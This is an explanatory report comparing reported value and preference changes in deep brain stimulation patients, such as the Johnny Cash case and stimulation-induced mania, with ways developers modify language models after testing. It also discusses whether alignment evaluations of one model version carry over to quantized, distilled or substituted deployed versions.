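# Do values survive changes to a mind's parts? Deep brain stimulation and modified language models

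## Deep brain stimulation, values, and ways of changing a model's parts

When doctors or engineers change one part of a system after testing the whole, someone must judge whether the system still has the values it had when it was tested. In medicine, this question arises with deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver adjustable electrical pulses to a chosen region of the brain. Some patients or their relatives have reported changes in the patient's tastes, personality or sense of self after the operation. Researchers dispute how common such changes are and whether the stimulation causes them. The same question arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers often compress, adjust or partly rebuild a model after testing it.

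Component substitution means replacing or altering part of a system while the system stays in use. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) only alters the brain, because its electrodes modulate the activity of existing tissue without taking over its function.

### How deep brain stimulation works

Before the operation, the surgical team combines brain scans into a three-dimensional map and calculates a safe path to the target. The surgeon passes a thin lead with electrodes along that path. The electrodes are typically 1.27 mm across and 1.5 mm high, according to *Focused Modulation of Brain Activity*. Wires under the skin connect the lead to a pulse generator, a device much like a heart pacemaker, which usually sits below the collarbone (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025, *Deep Brain Stimulation*).

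A clinician then programs the generator by choosing which electrodes carry current and setting the strength of each pulse (amplitude, in volts or milliamps depending on the device), how long it lasts (pulse width) and how many pulses arrive per second (frequency). Common ranges are 1 to 3.5 volts, 60 to 210 microseconds and 130 to 185 pulses per second. At 60 microseconds and 130 pulses per second, the pulses fill less than 1% of each second. According to the 2026 review *From lobotomy to connectomics*, clinicians usually start at about 130 pulses per second with short pulses and a low amplitude, then raise the amplitude according to how the patient responds.

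Doctors can keep adjusting the stimulation for years. In a *Case Report* on a patient with Meige syndrome, a disorder of involuntary facial movements, the doctors had reached 3.8 volts six months after surgery. A month later they switched to different electrodes at 1.3 volts, and after two years they set the device to alternate between two programs throughout the day. Conventional systems stimulate continuously, regardless of the patient's state. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer adaptive systems, which read brain signals and adjust the strength of stimulation as symptoms come and go.

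The most common target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus (STN), a small region of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select and control actions. Surgeons may instead choose the globus pallidus internus, another part of the basal ganglia. For essential tremor they usually target the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain. *A Reflection on Movement Disorders Fellowship Training in Deep Brain Stimulation* lists when US regulators authorized each use: thalamic stimulation for tremor in 1997, the two Parkinson's targets in 2002, dystonia (a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions) in 2003, obsessive-compulsive disorder in 2009 and epilepsy in 2018. Stimulation for depression and Alzheimer's disease remains experimental.

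Doctors who use deep brain stimulation to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder want to change what the patient feels and is driven to do. One of their targets is the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. In Parkinson's disease, the goal is to change movement, and a shift in mood or motivation is a side effect, though sometimes a welcome one.

Costin, Brehar and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Brain Stimulation* that no general theory of how DBS works as a treatment has emerged. Doctors at first thought of it as a reversible lesion, a way of silencing the target without destroying it. But the pulses also set off signals in nerve fibres that travel in both directions and change activity far from the electrode. Vachez and Creed (2020), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Modulates Reward-Related Behavior*, compared experiments on rodents and concluded that destroying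 or silencing the STN does not reproduce stimulation's effects on reward seeking.

The treatment is reversible in the sense that the patient can switch the device off and a surgeon can take it out. Switching it off stops the current at once but may not immediately return the brain to its earlier state. Inserting the lead can itself cause a small, temporary effect by injuring tissue, and long stimulation can lead brain circuits to adapt. Movement symptoms often respond quickly, while psychiatric symptoms may take weeks or months to respond.

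### How stimulation for movement can reach mood and motivation

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, sends signals to the basal ganglia, which pass them through the thalamus and back to the cortex. Several of these loops run side by side. A motor loop handles movement, an associative loop supports planning and flexible thinking, and a limbic loop links emotion and reward to the tendency to act. In a much simplified picture, when a thirsty person reaches for a glass, the limbic loop supplies the urge to drink, the associative loop plans the steps, and the motor loop moves the arm.

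All three loops involve the STN, which is tiny. *Anatomy and Connectivity of the Subthalamic Nucleus in Humans and Non-human Primates* (Emmi, Antonini and colleagues, 2020) cites five studies that measured its volume, three of which put it between 114 and 144 cubic millimetres, smaller than a pea. On the usual account, the motor territory lies towards the upper, outer and rear part, the associative territory lies below it, and the limbic territory is at the inner tip, with connections to the nucleus accumbens. Surgeons aim for the motor territory.

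Whether the current stays there depends on the settings and the placement. *Using Directional Deep Brain Stimulation to Co-activate the Subthalamic Nucleus* applies a model in which a current of 1.4 milliamps activates fibres within about 2.5 mm of the electrode. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 65 cubic millimetres, roughly half that of an average STN. *Analysis of patient-specific stimulation with segmented leads in the subthalamic nucleus* modelled nine patients and found that at therapeutic currents the activated tissue mostly stayed inside the nucleus or within 1 mm of its edge. This is reassuring about the tissue around the STN, but the current could still reach the non-motor territories inside it.

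Stimulation can also reach non-motor circuits in ways other than the spread of current. The branches of a single STN neuron can extend up to half a millimetre, so a cell in one territory may pick up stimulation in the next. Signals can also travel along the fibres to distant regions, including those that handle reward. The borders between territories are also in doubt. Emmi and colleagues cite several authors who question how separate the loops are, and Bertrand, Chabardes and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of the subthalamic nucleus to motor, cognitive and limbic processes*, call the division of the STN into territories a matter of debate. If the loops mix inside the nucleus, even a perfectly placed electrode would affect more than movement.

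When current does reach limbic areas, it can temporarily change a patient's mood, and clinicians can often correct this by adjusting the stimulation settings. Patients may also change for reasons that have little to do with where the current goes. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point to living with a device in one's head and to the new work and family life that can follow when symptoms ease. Parkinson's disease and the drugs used to treat it can also affect personality.

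### Traits, preferences, values and life stories

"Personality change" can mean several things, only some of which involve values. Wilt and colleagues sort the evidence using the psychologist Dan McAdams's division of personality into three layers.

The first layer consists of dispositional traits, which are broad, stable patterns of feeling and behaviour. For example, a woman who chats easily with strangers at the bus stop, at work and on holiday shows the trait of extraversion.

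The second layer, characteristic adaptations, contains the goals, plans, beliefs and values a person uses to deal with their own circumstances. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, describe personal values as broad and mostly stable life goals that guide a person across situations. When this report compares patients with models, "value" means a lasting standard by which an agent ranks outcomes and judges its own preferences. The same woman acts on a value if she hands back the extra money when a cashier gives her too much change, because she thinks honesty matters more than a few coins.

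The third layer is narrative identity, the life story people tell to connect their past, present and imagined future. The woman might explain that a strict but kind teacher led her to become a teacher herself.

A preference is only a disposition to choose one option over another. It may be trivial and easy to reverse, like her habit of ordering tea instead of coffee. If she switched to coffee after an operation, few people would think that her values had changed, but they might if she began to keep the extra change. She might have stopped caring about honesty, or she might care as much as ever and give in to an impulse that she later regrets. The difference is in how she judges her own behaviour, which an observer can't determine from her actions alone.

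Wilt and colleagues exclude psychiatric conditions other than personality disorders from their scheme, so depression after surgery would not by itself count as a change in any layer, however different the patient seemed. They also note that most studies of DBS and personality have measured traits, and few have looked at the layer that contains values.

In a language model, "value" means the measurable pattern of choices that plays the role a person's values play, such as how consistently the model puts honesty ahead of pleasing the user. This definition leaves open whether the model has anything like a person's inner standards.

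### Five operations on a language model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. When a user types something, the program turns the text into more numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms them using its own weights, and the last one produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the text, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. Most current models are Transformers, which use attention layers to relate each word to the words before it.

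Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and *d* is the direction, the next layers receive *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), a common way to find *d* is to compare the average activations for two contrasting groups of examples, such as opposite answers to the same prompts. Disturbing the activations can make a model less fluent or worse at reasoning, according to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026).

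Model editing is a targeted change to the weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. An editor might want the model to give a new answer when asked who runs a certain company, however the user phrases the question, without changing anything else. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) treats both requirements as tests of a good edit. It is hard to guarantee that nothing else changes. ROME, a 2022 method, treats one block of weights as a kind of lookup table and overwrites a single entry, but *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that it has no explicit mechanism to protect the other facts in that block.

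Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each can be stored in fewer bits. Four bits, for example, allow only sixteen distinct levels. Tsigkounakis, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Quantization of Large Models with Weight Outliers and Sparsity* (2026) that the rounding errors can impair the model. But quantization typically cuts memory use by a factor of two to eight, and *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) says this saving makes it practical to run models on ordinary laptops.

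Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and of the same type, though *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes a student with a different architecture. The student has its own weights, so it may not work internally as the teacher does, even where the two give the same answers.

Architecture conversion replaces a type of component, such as the attention layers, and retrains the model to recover its behaviour. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) explains that developers do this to get a faster model without the expense of training one from scratch. They often keep a few of the original attention layers. In *Distill-then-Replace* (2026), each new layer receives the same input as the attention layer it will replace, and training reduces the average squared difference between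 their outputs.

Of the five methods, architecture conversion is closest to the ordinary idea of swapping a part. Steering is most like DBS because it acts on a running system and can be switched off, but differences between brains and models limit the comparison.

### When the tested model is not the model in use

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the evidence that a model is aligned comes from tests on one version of it, and those results are useful only as far as they hold for the version people go on to use.

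Even one company can have several versions of a model to test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the developers take snapshots at various points in training and also have a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots. Fable and Mythos have identical weights but different safeguards, so the card also has to specify which of the two each test used. Developers have not always been this clear about which version they tested. When OpenAI published a system card for its o1 model in 2024, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the tests were not run on the version of o1 that OpenAI had released.

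A model can change again after release. Many companies run models whose weights are public and sell access to them. Large models are expensive to run, so these companies have a reason to offer a smaller or quantized variant, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. Honest companies also run models differently, for example with different standing instructions or different amounts of randomness in word choice. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies this variety as the main obstacle to detecting a substitution from the text alone. A customer may therefore have no easy way to tell which version wrote an answer. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) warns against assuming that a full model's test results carry over evenly to its quantized version.

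## Case reports of patients whose tastes or conduct changed

Ethicists who ask whether DBS changes a person's identity have focused on patients whose behaviour changed sharply, as Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) observe in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of the treatment. These ethicists learn about such patients largely from case reports, in which doctors describe one person in detail.

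### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), of Amsterdam's Academic Medical Center, describe a patient they call Mr. B. in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*. He was 59 when he came to them and had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He feared uncertainty and anything illogical, hoarded, and kept seeking reassurance. Drugs and behavioural therapy had not helped enough. He scored 33 out of 40 on the Yale-Brown scale, which measures the disorder's severity, and this put him in the extremely severe range.

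In December 2006 surgeons implanted a lead on each side of Mr. B.'s brain, aimed at the nucleus accumbens. His doctors settled on 5 volts at 185 pulses per second. Within six weeks his anxiety and obsessions had eased and he could put off his compulsions. The team then added more behavioural therapy, and by six months his symptom score had fallen to 8, which counts as mild. His anxiety and depression had almost gone. He felt calm and assertive, and he began calling himself "Mr. B. II", the new and improved version.

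Music had never mattered much to the patient. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones, and his taste had stayed the same for decades. About half a year after surgery for deep brain stimulation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs. He preferred the later performances because Cash's voice was fuller by then, and he walked back and forth as he listened, feeling like the hero of a film. For years he played almost nothing else and never tired of it. But when the stimulators ran out of power or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash's music without being aware of it and went back to his old favourites.

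### Reward, confidence or a new compulsion

Mantione and colleagues favour the explanation that stimulation changed how rewarding he found music. The nucleus accumbens is active when people hear music they enjoy, and the same group had earlier found that stimulating it restored patients' reward processing. Musical taste usually forms by early adulthood and then lasts, so it is unusual for it to change suddenly at 60. It is also unusual never to tire of a song. His old taste returned immediately when the batteries failed, and the group takes this as a sign of a direct causal link.

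But a general boost to reward should have made the Rolling Stones sound better too, and Mr. B. stopped playing them. The doctors suggest that stimulation may have altered how the accumbens and the cortex together process rhythm and tone, the two things Mr. B. singled out in Cash's songs. It is also unclear how much the accumbens itself contributed, because the surgeons aimed the deepest contacts there but the current came from the upper two on each lead.

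Another possibility is that the taste followed from his new confidence. Cash's songs suited the man he felt he had become, and he remarked that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS". This would explain why he chose Cash and why he became a fan only once he was much better. Mantione and colleagues accept that self-esteem may have contributed, but note that it explains only part of the differences in people's musical taste.

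The battery failures don't settle the matter, because mood can change along with taste when stimulation stops. In *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, de Koning, Figee and colleagues (2016) found that similar patients' anxiety and depression worsened during a week without stimulation and eased within hours of its return. Another man with the disorder, described in *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment*, forgot his charger on a four-day trip. After the battery ran out, his obsessions, depression and suicidal feelings returned over about 24 hours. Mr. B. may likewise have lost his confidence first and stopped liking Johnny Cash as a result.

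The doctors also asked whether he had exchanged one compulsion for another. Listening to only one singer looks compulsive, but he listened for pleasure, did not feel compelled, and had no anxiety beforehand or distress if someone stopped him. Under the clinical definition of a compulsion, that is a good reason to reject the idea, though the evidence is mostly his own account. The battery failures don't help settle the question either, since a substitute for his old compulsions might also disappear when the old ones returned.

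Whichever of the three explanations is right, the doctors documented a change in Mr. B.'s musical preferences. They do not describe him as judging other people, or his own conduct, by new standards. "Mr. B. II" does suggest that he saw himself as beginning a new chapter, but a person can feel that way after any long illness ends.

*Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* summarizes the case of a 47-year-old woman who received stimulation in the same region for the same disorder. Her Yale-Brown score fell from 38 to 2, and the time she spent on obsessions and compulsions fell from 20 hours a day to less than one. Seven months after surgery, she realized that she no longer depended on her compulsions but still depended on cigarettes. She quit smoking and reported no cravings. At her two-year check, she weighed 71 kg, down from 107. Stimulation may have reduced her appetite for food and nicotine.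 Or she may have wanted to be healthier all along but been too ill to act on it, in which case her conduct changed but her values did not.

### A choice between judgement and movement

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) report a far more damaging change in *Manipulation of mental competence*. Their patient, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease, had been receiving stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus for three years when he entered hospital with mania, a state of elevated mood with agitation, inflated self-esteem and impulsive behaviour. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts. A mood stabilizer did not help. His doctors considered him mentally incompetent to make decisions about his own treatment.

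When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned. But his movement symptoms grew so severe that he could not leave his bed, and the doctors could find no setting that controlled them without disturbing his mood. Leentjens and colleagues add in their 2017 article that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as his disease progressed.

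His remaining options were to live in a nursing home, bedridden but with a clear mind, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks acceptably. The doctors considered him competent when he was not receiving stimulation, and in that state he chose stimulation and the ward. He then entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment, as he wished.

In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) distinguish two effects that stimulation can have on a patient's decisions. It can make a patient unable to decide at all, or it can lead a patient who remains competent to decide differently. They use this man as an example of lost competence. His debts are therefore poor evidence that his values had changed, because a man who cannot weigh consequences may spend recklessly while caring about the same things as before.

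His choice of the ward is better evidence of what he valued, because he made it with the stimulator off. His mind was clear when he decided that being able to move mattered more to him than staying lucid. He was also bedridden at the time, which must have influenced him. Whether such a choice is authentic is a question for philosophers, but Richter (2026) warns in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that their interpretations of individual patients' decisions can be speculative.

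### A mania that outlasted the current

Changes do not always reverse when stimulation stops. In *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, Mosley, Marsh and colleagues (2018) describe a 64-year-old factory supervisor with Parkinson's disease. He had a history of depression, but neither he nor his family had a history of bipolar disorder.

His mood lifted as soon as stimulation began. Six months later he told interviewers that he had not felt depressed or anxious since and now enjoyed company. He had also become more aggressive in speech, but he said of this, "I think it was always in me". His wife was glad that he spent his days fishing or with friends instead of in front of the television. Both of them strongly resisted any change to the settings.

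Nine months after the operation, doctors switched on another contact on the right side to treat his remaining movement symptoms. Using a model, the team estimated that stimulation from that contact activated about 52% of the nucleus's limbic territory and only 17% of its motor territory. A week after he went home, his family reported that he was irritable and preoccupied with gambling. He refused to come back for an adjustment. Police later stopped him for dangerous driving, and a psychiatric assessment found him floridly manic. He believed that his doctors were conspiring with senior police officers to ruin his reputation, came to believe that his wife was involved, and threatened to kill her.

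Doctors turned the device off. His Parkinson's symptoms returned at once, but the mania continued, and he stayed in hospital against his will, taking lithium and an antipsychotic. He went home after six weeks. At his and his family's request, the doctors then restarted the device and slowly raised the stimulation to its earlier level. The good mood came back without the mania. He never accepted that he had been ill, or that the stimulation had anything to do with it.

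Mosley and colleagues suspect that the long stimulation had produced lasting changes in circuits that normally restrain behaviour. The timing, and his later good health on the earlier settings, suggest that the additional contact triggered the episode. But he was still taking lithium when stimulation resumed, which may have protected him. He may have refused to see the episode as an illness because he judged his behaviour by new standards, or because he lacked insight, as he had during the mania.

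A change that persists without stimulation may also have had little to do with the stimulation. In *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient*, Maatoug, Valero-Cabré and colleagues (2020) describe a man whose Yale-Brown score fell from 22 to 3 after three months of supposed stimulation. A routine check then found that the battery was flat, and nobody could tell when it had run out. The doctors left it flat, and a year later he scored 7. Maatoug and colleagues consider a placebo effect, small injuries from inserting the leads, spontaneous recovery, and a lasting benefit from a short period of real stimulation combined with his medication, but one patient's history is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

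### What a single case can and cannot establish

Mr. B.'s case is stronger in this respect, because his taste went back when the current stopped. His age and upbringing were the same before and after a battery failed, so they cannot explain why his taste changed. His case is good evidence that a change of this kind can happen and that, in him, it depended on the current, either directly or through his mood. The evidence would be stronger if his doctors had planned the interruptions. Mantione and colleagues do not record how many failures there were or how long each lasted, and Mr. B. may have noticed his symptoms returning and guessed the cause.

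Case reports don't show how often such changes happen, because doctors write up striking patients. Leentjens and colleagues warn of a high risk of publication bias in case histories and small series. Research on stopping stimulation in Parkinson's disease shows how large the distortion can be. Case reports had described patients who collapsed dangerously after their batteries ran out. Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 210 patients for *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*. They found 28 whose batteries had shut down, of whom only three had needed intensive care.

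The chart review *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (2021) covers 82 patients, nine of whom (11%) developed raised mood from stimulation. Episodes lasted from minutes to months, and according to the review, such episodes rarely meet the formal criteria for mania. The debtor and the factory supervisor are therefore severe examples of an effect that is usually milder. Mr. B.'s doctors give no such figure for changes in musical taste.

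Case reports can also miss changes that nobody mentions. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (Mandat, Hurwitz and Honey, 2006) describes two patients who moved much better after surgery and had no complaints. Their families reported harmful behaviour typical of a milder form of mania, which stopped when the stimulation settings were changed. A clinic that asks about tremor or compulsions might never hear about a less obvious change, such as a loss of interest in one's church.

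These doctors rated obsessions, mood and movement, and recorded whatever else the patient or the family brought up, but none of them measured values. Meier and D'Sa propose asking patients about important treatment decisions twice, with the device on and with it off. Different answers would still need interpreting. In their invented example, a woman with bowel cancer has a low mood when the device is on and is less willing to face a long operation that might prolong her life. With the device off, she feels able to go through with the operation. She may want to live just as much in both states, and only find the recovery less bearable to contemplate when the device is on.

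## Experiments with the stimulator switched on and off

In an on-off comparison, researchers test the same person with the stimulator on and with it off, for example by questioning them in each state. Battery failures interrupted Mr. B.'s liking for Johnny Cash by accident, but in an experiment researchers choose when to stop the current and can vary which state comes first. They have made many such comparisons in people with Parkinson's disease who have electrodes in the STN, usually by asking them to make choices about small sums of money.

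### Learning from wins and losses

In *Deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus modulates sensitivity to decision outcome*, Seymour, Barbe and colleagues (2016) tested 22 patients in Cologne who had received their implants at least three months earlier. Each patient did the tasks twice in one day, in random order, once with the stimulator on and once after it had been off for an hour. All had stopped taking their dopamine drugs at least 12 hours before, so that the drugs would not affect the comparison.

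The patients played a game of 360 trials, choosing one of four abstract pictures in each. A choice could bring a green token worth €1, a red token that cost €1, both or neither. Every picture had its own chance of a win and its own chance of a loss. These chances drifted slowly and independently, so patients had to keep learning. They had up to ten seconds for each choice and received their net winnings afterwards.

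On average, the patients won €7.82 with stimulation and €15.50 without it. Their responses to losses differed most between the two states. After a loss, they chose the same picture again 49% of the time with stimulation and 37% without. After a win, they did so 92% of the time with stimulation and 94% without, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Overall, they repeated their last choice about equally often in both states, so they had not simply become restless or stuck in a habit.

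To find out which part of the decision had changed, Seymour and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices. The model keeps a running score of wins and losses for each picture, giving recent outcomes the most weight. The learning rate sets how quickly older outcomes fade, and the sensitivity sets how strongly the scores influence the next choice. A separate term accounts for any tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome.

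| Average estimate | Stimulation off | Stimulation on | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wins | 4.46 | 2.86 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to losses (size) | 2.43 | 1.85 | Yes |
| Learning rate for wins | 0.42 | 0.46 | No |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.59 | 0.63 | No |
| Tendency to repeat | 2.38 | 2.40 | No |

According to this analysis, patients learned at the same pace whether the stimulator was on or off, but what they had learned influenced their choices less when it was on.

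### What is valued and how strongly it governs choice

The model turns scores into choices with a standard formula, the softmax rule. If *V*ᵢ is the value of option *i* and *β* is the person's sensitivity, the probability of choosing *i* is

P(*i*) = exp(*βV*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*βV*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. When *β* is zero, the person chooses at random. As *β* grows, the person chooses the best option almost every time. Seymour and colleagues used separate sensitivities for wins and losses in place of a single *β*.

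In an invented example, a person chooses between two options worth 0.7 and 0.3, a difference of 0.4. At a sensitivity of 5, they choose the first option 88% of the time, because 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.4)) is 0.88. At a sensitivity of 2.5, they choose it 73% of the time. They still rank the first option above the second, but now go against that ranking in about one choice in four instead of one in eight. If the two values had swapped while the sensitivity stayed at 5, they would choose the first option only 12% of the time. A fall in sensitivity can bring choices closer to an even split, but only a change of ranking makes the person choose the second option more often than the first.

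A value is a standard for ranking outcomes, so a patient whose sensitivity falls may keep the same values but act on them less reliably. The woman who hands back extra change would still think honesty mattered more than the coins, but she would keep them more often. Mr. B.'s ranking, by contrast, changed when the current was on, and he preferred Johnny Cash to the Rolling Stones.

The ranking can also change if one sensitivity falls further than the other. Based on the averages in the table, a win counted about 1.8 times as much as a loss with the stimulator off and about 1.5 times as much with it on. Seymour and colleagues found no reliable change in this trade-off, but a real shift of that size could reverse the order of two pictures, one with frequent wins and losses and the other with few of either.

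We also can't tell from choices alone why sensitivity fell. The softmax rule depends only on *β* multiplied by *V*, so halving every value has the same effect as halving the sensitivity. A patient who cared half as much about every euro would behave exactly like one who cared as much as before but chose more erratically. The first patient would also still rank his options in the same order, though his relatives might well feel that something important about him had changed.

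### Money now or money later

Some researchers have asked whether stimulation changes how much weight patients give to the future. That weight is closer to a lasting standard than a liking for one picture is. In a common model, a sum *A* that arrives after a delay *T* is worth *A* / (1 + *kT*) today, and less patient people have a larger *k*.

Seymour and colleagues gave the same 22 patients 220 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. The amounts ranged from €1 to €100 and the delays from 3 to 48 weeks, and each patient received one of the payments they chose. Patients took the sooner sum 120.5 times on average with stimulation and 117.1 times without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their choices were, if anything, slightly more consistent with stimulation on, which counts against the idea that it had simply made them careless in the picture game. Stimulation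 may weaken the influence of values learned by trial and error without affecting choices between sums stated on a screen.

One weakness of this design is that the patients answered the same 220 questions twice in a day. In a pilot, Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016), in *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, found that patients often remembered their earlier answers and tried to repeat them, which would hide a real effect. Remembering 220 answers is harder than remembering the 66 in that study, but some of the problem may remain.

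Seinstra and colleagues assigned each of 40 patients to a single condition, with stimulation on or off and drugs on or off. A nurse or doctor switched the device off or left it on without telling the patient or the experimenter who ran the tasks. Patients then chose between money now and €20 or €30 in three, six or nine months. The researchers excluded eight patients who often failed simple checks, for example by choosing nothing now over €20 later. That left 18 patients with stimulation and 14 without.

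Patients with stimulation chose the immediate sum an average of 33.2 times out of 66, and those without chose it 27.1 times. Based on the average estimates of *k*, €30 in six months was worth about €14 today with stimulation and €18 without. The difference was not statistically reliable, and it shrank when the researchers adjusted for age and self-rated impulsiveness. A further analysis, which started by treating "no effect" and "some effect" as equally likely, put the probability of no effect between 73% and 81%, depending on the measure.

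Seinstra and colleagues conclude with some confidence that any short-term effect would be tiny, but their data do not rule out a larger one. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and standard errors, runs from about 5 fewer immediate choices with stimulation to about 17 more. Odds of three or four to one in favour of no effect are modest evidence, and the researchers partly acknowledge this by mentioning their low statistical power.

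Torta, Vizzari and colleagues (2012), in *Impulsivities and Parkinson's Disease*, measured impatience in another way. Their 21 patients guessed whether a token lay under a red or a blue box, then bet points on the guess. Possible bets appeared one after another, rising in some rounds and falling in others. A patient who always took the first bet, whether it was high or low, was probably unwilling to wait. Stimulation had no detectable effect on impatience, the quality of the guesses or how closely patients matched their bets to the odds.

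Thirteen of these patients also filled in questionnaires in both states. They rated themselves as more impulsive with the stimulator off, but they did not bet more impulsively. Torta and colleagues had asked them to answer according to how they felt at that moment, and tremor and stiffness may have made it harder to concentrate with the stimulator off. A patient's report of having changed is therefore separate evidence from a change in the patient's choices.

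Taken together, the three experiments make a large, immediate loss of patience unlikely. They can't rule out a small one.

### Deciding too soon

Researchers have found a more consistent effect on how long patients think before they act. In 2007, Frank, Samanta and colleagues reported in *Hold your horses* that stimulation interfered with the normal tendency to slow down when conflicting options make a choice difficult. With the current on, patients sped up on such choices instead. Taking their dopamine drugs made no difference to this.

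*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research that followed. It describes the STN as part of a circuit that delays action while the brain gathers evidence. In the usual model, evidence for one option over another builds up, with some noise, until it reaches a threshold and the person acts. A lower threshold produces faster choices and more mistakes. Several on-off studies have found that continuous stimulation lowers the threshold when caution would help.

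One experiment in the review gives unusually good evidence that the current itself is responsible. Patients judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while the stimulator switched on and off in short bursts. When the current was on between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared, patients no longer took extra care on difficult trials. Current at other times did not have this effect. Tremor or discomfort could hardly have come and gone within a tenth of a second, so general relief from symptoms cannot explain the result.

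A lower threshold might also explain why patients did worse in the picture game. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of choosing the better of two options is 1 / (1 + exp(−*av*)), where *a* is the distance between the thresholds and *v* is the average speed at which evidence builds up. This is the two-option softmax formula with *av* in place of sensitivity times the difference in value. Lowering the threshold therefore has the same effect on choices as lowering sensitivity, so researchers need response times to tell the two apart.

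Seymour and colleagues consider whether stimulation made their patients decide too soon. Patients did respond faster with stimulation, in 676 milliseconds on average instead of 769. But deciding too soon should hurt choices most when the options are close in value, and on those trials patients chose the better picture 60% of the time with stimulation and 59% without. They may still have cut short their weighing of the options in a way that response times do not reveal, or the outcomes may actually have influenced them less.

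Later experiments on effort have not settled which explanation is right. In *Double dissociation of dopamine and subthalamic nucleus stimulation*, Pagnier, Asaad and Frank (2024) varied both dopamine drugs and stimulation while patients decided whether rewards were worth the effort. The drugs changed the balance between costs and benefits, whereas stimulation lowered the decision threshold. Herz and colleagues make the same division, and on their account the drugs come closer than stimulation to changing what patients weigh.

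Other results fit this less well. *Impulse Control Disorders and Effort‐Based Decision‐Making in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Amstutz, Petermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a small on-off study in which stimulation made patients faster and less sensitive to both effort and reward. *Subthalamic nucleus stimulation normalises effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* (Atkinson-Clement, Cavazzini and colleagues, 2018) found that stimulation made patients' choices about effort indistinguishable from those of healthy people, while the drug levodopa alone changed nothing. If that is right, the choices patients make with the stimulator off may be the ones the disease has distorted.

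Amstutz and colleagues' own study tested ten patients before surgery and four months after it, rather than with the stimulator on and off. The patients decided whether to squeeze a handle in return for virtual apples worth about a cent each. They accepted 82.2% of offers both times, while their average decision time fell from 1.96 to 1.67 seconds. An analysis that added 33 patients with long-standing implants also linked stimulation to faster decisions. The unchanged acceptance rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten patients' drug doses had fallen by more than half, and the effects of stimulation and lower doses could have cancelled out. A patient who became less sensitive to reward might also accept more poor offers and refuse more good ones, leaving the total about the same.

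A person can decide too soon without any change in preferences. Herz and colleagues give the example of a patient with poor balance who gets up from a chair too quickly. This patient presumably wants to avoid a fall as much as ever. They also note that most studies have found no effect of stimulation on choices that depend less on speed. In the exceptions they cite, stimulation led patients to take more risks or to keep gambling to win back their losses.

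### Bets at even odds

*Intermittent subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces risk-aversive behavior in human subjects* (Patel, Herrington and colleagues, 2018) reports a shift in the opposite direction. Patients played a card game against a computer, with the cards 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. After seeing their own card, they bet either $5 or $20 that it was higher than the computer's. A patient with a 6 was as likely to win as to lose, so neither bet was better on average and the choice depended on the patient's attitude to risk.

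On some of these even-odds rounds, the researchers delivered one second of stimulation just before the patient chose, at a voltage too low for the patient to feel. Patients placed the high bet 48% of the time without stimulation and 33% of the time with it. The same pulse at the start of the round, before patients saw their card, had no effect.

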